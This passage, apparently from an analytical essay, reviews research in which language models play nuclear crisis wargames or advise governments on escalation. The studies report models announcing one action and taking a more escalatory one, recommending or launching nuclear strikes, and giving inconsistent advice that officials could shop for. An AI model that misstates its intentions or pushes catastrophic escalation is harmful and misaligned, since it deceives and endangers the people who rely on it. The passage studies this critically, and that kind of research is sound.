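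On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne's program gave each action a hidden value between -95 and 1,000, with a limited nuclear strike at 450. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and showed the change only to the side that had chosen the action.

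Separating a player's forecast from its choice shows whether the player misjudged its opponent or judged correctly and accepted the risk. Historians can rarely tell these apart as clearly. But the distinction is only as reliable as the link between a model's written reasoning and its choice, which is uncertain. For example, GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote that its position was deteriorating but held back anyway.

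By Payne's count, 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear use and 76 per cent reached threats against cities. The first figure may be slightly high because it includes every action valued at 450 or more, and some of those are threats. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule produced it twice from less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight concession options, whereas Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962.

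The table excludes the games that models played against themselves from the wins. Forecast errors are in points on the hidden scale.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Average forecast error | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 | Almost none |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 | Expected too little aggression |
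| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 | Expected too much aggression |

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne concludes that the model's training had made it restrained only up to a point, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this restraint.

That may be right, but the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would mean the end of the government and the execution or imprisonment of its leaders. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. To do so, he would have to run the same story with and without a time limit.

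Payne relates the forecasting errors to the work of Robert Jervis, who studied misperception and the security dilemma. GPT-5.2 kept predicting that its opponents would show restraint, but they kept escalating. Payne likens this to governments underestimating each other's resolve before 1914. GPT-5.2 also attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, although Claude was doing it deliberately. Claude once recognised that both sides were in a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply on the same turn.

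The three models did not share a bias, however. Only Gemini tended to expect more aggression than occurred, as a leader who judges rivals harshly would. Some of GPT-5.2's errors may not have been wishful thinking. Claude usually did what it announced at low levels of escalation, but exceeded its announcements 60 to 70 per cent of the time at higher levels. A forecaster who trusted Claude's early record would have made the same errors.

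Gemini made a similar error about GPT-5.2. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into full-scale war. Gemini's forecast was reasonable given GPT-5.2's earlier moves, but it gave too little weight to the approaching deadline.

### Do the rules cause the escalation?

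Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further on each turn, so conceding meant losing territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. The models could see from earlier turns how territory had moved. This may be why opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

The rules of Payne's game also removed most of the waste that makes war puzzling in Fearon's account. One side's gain was the other's loss, and damage mattered mainly because it weakened a side's forces. The prompts included warnings of catastrophe, but one side still won unless both launched everything on the same turn. Peace would have saved so little that even a perfectly rational player would have had little reason to settle.

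League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, discovered the importance of the rules when their own game failed to escalate. In it, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, confronted each other over a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and could propose any move they liked. In the first version, the countries avoided war despite some demonstrations of nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon in use.

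In bargaining terms, the new goal required Red to reject compromise. Red resembles a leader whose reference point is the whole prize, except that the designers set Red's reference point. League and Dawson suspect that such goals explain much of the escalation in earlier studies. But they ran each version only a few times and do not name the model. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so they cannot separate the effect of the goal from that of the menu. They propose running a few hundred games with one fixed version of a model, varying the goal and the menu separately.

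Two larger tests suggest that giving models a menu of options is not enough to make them recommend nuclear use often. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to advise governments in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Although the models chose from a list, each recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

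Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, also gave models a menu of options, but told them that their leaders expected to win and that the enemy could not retaliate. In this game, a nuclear strike guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched one in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version, even when it was already winning. The same model almost never recommended nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Its advice evidently depends heavily on the goals designers give it and the consequences they say a strike would have.

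Comparing Payne's 95 per cent of games with Jensen and colleagues' 2 per cent of answers also exaggerates the difference. The average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices. If each independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the stories, the rules and the way the players provoked each other.

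Panda and Reddie (*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, 2026) blame the texts that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and much less with how to accept a defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, because a model could learn from the texts how to coerce an opponent, while its goal could determine whether it tries.

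### Evidence about leaders

Panda and Reddie mainly object that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who would fight a war. Payne himself treats such games as a way to study crises only if researchers first establish where the models reason as people do. The Hoover Institution's comparison of models with experts found both similarities and differences, so researchers cannot assume that the two will match in a new crisis.

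Because models learn from human writing, an error that resembles a human one has two possible explanations. GPT-5.2 may have a tendency like the one Jervis described, or it may be reproducing reasoning common in books about 1914. League and Dawson saw something like the second in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of earlier events in the game.

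In Payne's tournament, some of the resemblance came from the prompts. GPT-5.2 described Gemini as having a "dangerously high risk tolerance" and a taste for dramatic gestures. The intelligence briefing in the prompts had described the leader of one of the two countries in almost the same words, though Payne presents such assessments as perceptive.

The same problem affects the games most like a contest over a lead in AI, in which a rising power challenged a declining one. Payne reports that preventive reasoning appeared in all of them, and treats this as support for the theory that declining powers fight to preserve their status. But one player was told in its prompt that it was a "declining hegemon" and that appearing weak would speed up its decline. The result shows that models can follow the logic of preventive war when the prompt supplies it.

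Researchers could test this better by first giving a model only the numbers from the two-period example, in which the declining state should attack if its chance of winning tomorrow falls below 0.2. They could then add the story of a declining power and see whether the model attacks at a higher chance of winning tomorrow than it did with the numbers alone. This would measure the story's effect on the model, but researchers would have to give officials the same test to learn whether it affects them too.

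Results also change with details unrelated to strategy. When the strike in Touchent's game was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese, while Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in either language. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised Sonnet's rate to 93 per cent, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37 per cent. These figures come from only 30 runs each and a very artificial game, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

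People are sensitive to wording too, and chose differently between the same disease programmes when the outcomes were described as deaths rather than lives saved. But a researcher cannot know which prompt, if any, makes a model behave like a particular leader. Repeating the simulation does not solve this. League and Dawson point out that every run of a model has the same built-in biases, so a thousand games measure one player precisely rather than sampling a thousand leaders. Like people in a wargame, the models also have no office to lose. These simulations are therefore weak evidence that a president or a general secretary would misread a rival, and even weaker evidence about whether private stakes would lead either of them to attack.

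### Evidence about a new adviser

The same results are directly relevant to a government that asks a model for advice, whether or not the model's tendencies resemble human psychology. People with a little knowledge of AI seem especially likely to trust such advice too much.

Inconsistency is the most practical problem. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five answers to the same question about escalation agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, which may account for some of the variation, but an official could easily change the order too.

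Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If five officials separately ask it the same question, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one gets that recommendation. An official who already wants to make a threat could keep asking until the model recommends one, then present its answer as independent support.

Models are also inconsistent when they write their own recommendations. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five older models for advice in a crisis between the United States and China, and each model gave answers that differed in substance. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than random variation did. A consistent model is also not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the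 most consistent model on Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Advice also depended on which country asked for it. In otherwise identical situations, the eight models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in an average of 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. The difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a sample of answers that the researchers examined closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But an American analyst who asked a model to play North Korea in order to predict its behaviour could not tell from the answer alone whether it reflected the country's doctrine or its reputation.

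The way officials describe a crisis can also influence the advice they get from a model. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then recommended nuclear threats or strikes significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. One of them, GPT-5.2, did so 4 points more often, a much smaller change than in Payne's games. An official who describes a rival's AI project as a threat to national survival might likewise get more aggressive advice and mistake it for confirmation of his fears. None of these tests involved an AI project, though, or showed whether officials would act on the advice.

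Governments could check a model for the bias Friedman found in officials by asking it to estimate the chance that sabotaging a rival's data centre would succeed and, in a separate conversation, the chance that it would fail. They would need to repeat the test on the exact system they use, including its instructions and documents, and again after every update. None of the models named in these studies came out in the second half of 2026, and the differences between Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus suggest that one model's results are a poor guide even to those of a closely related model.
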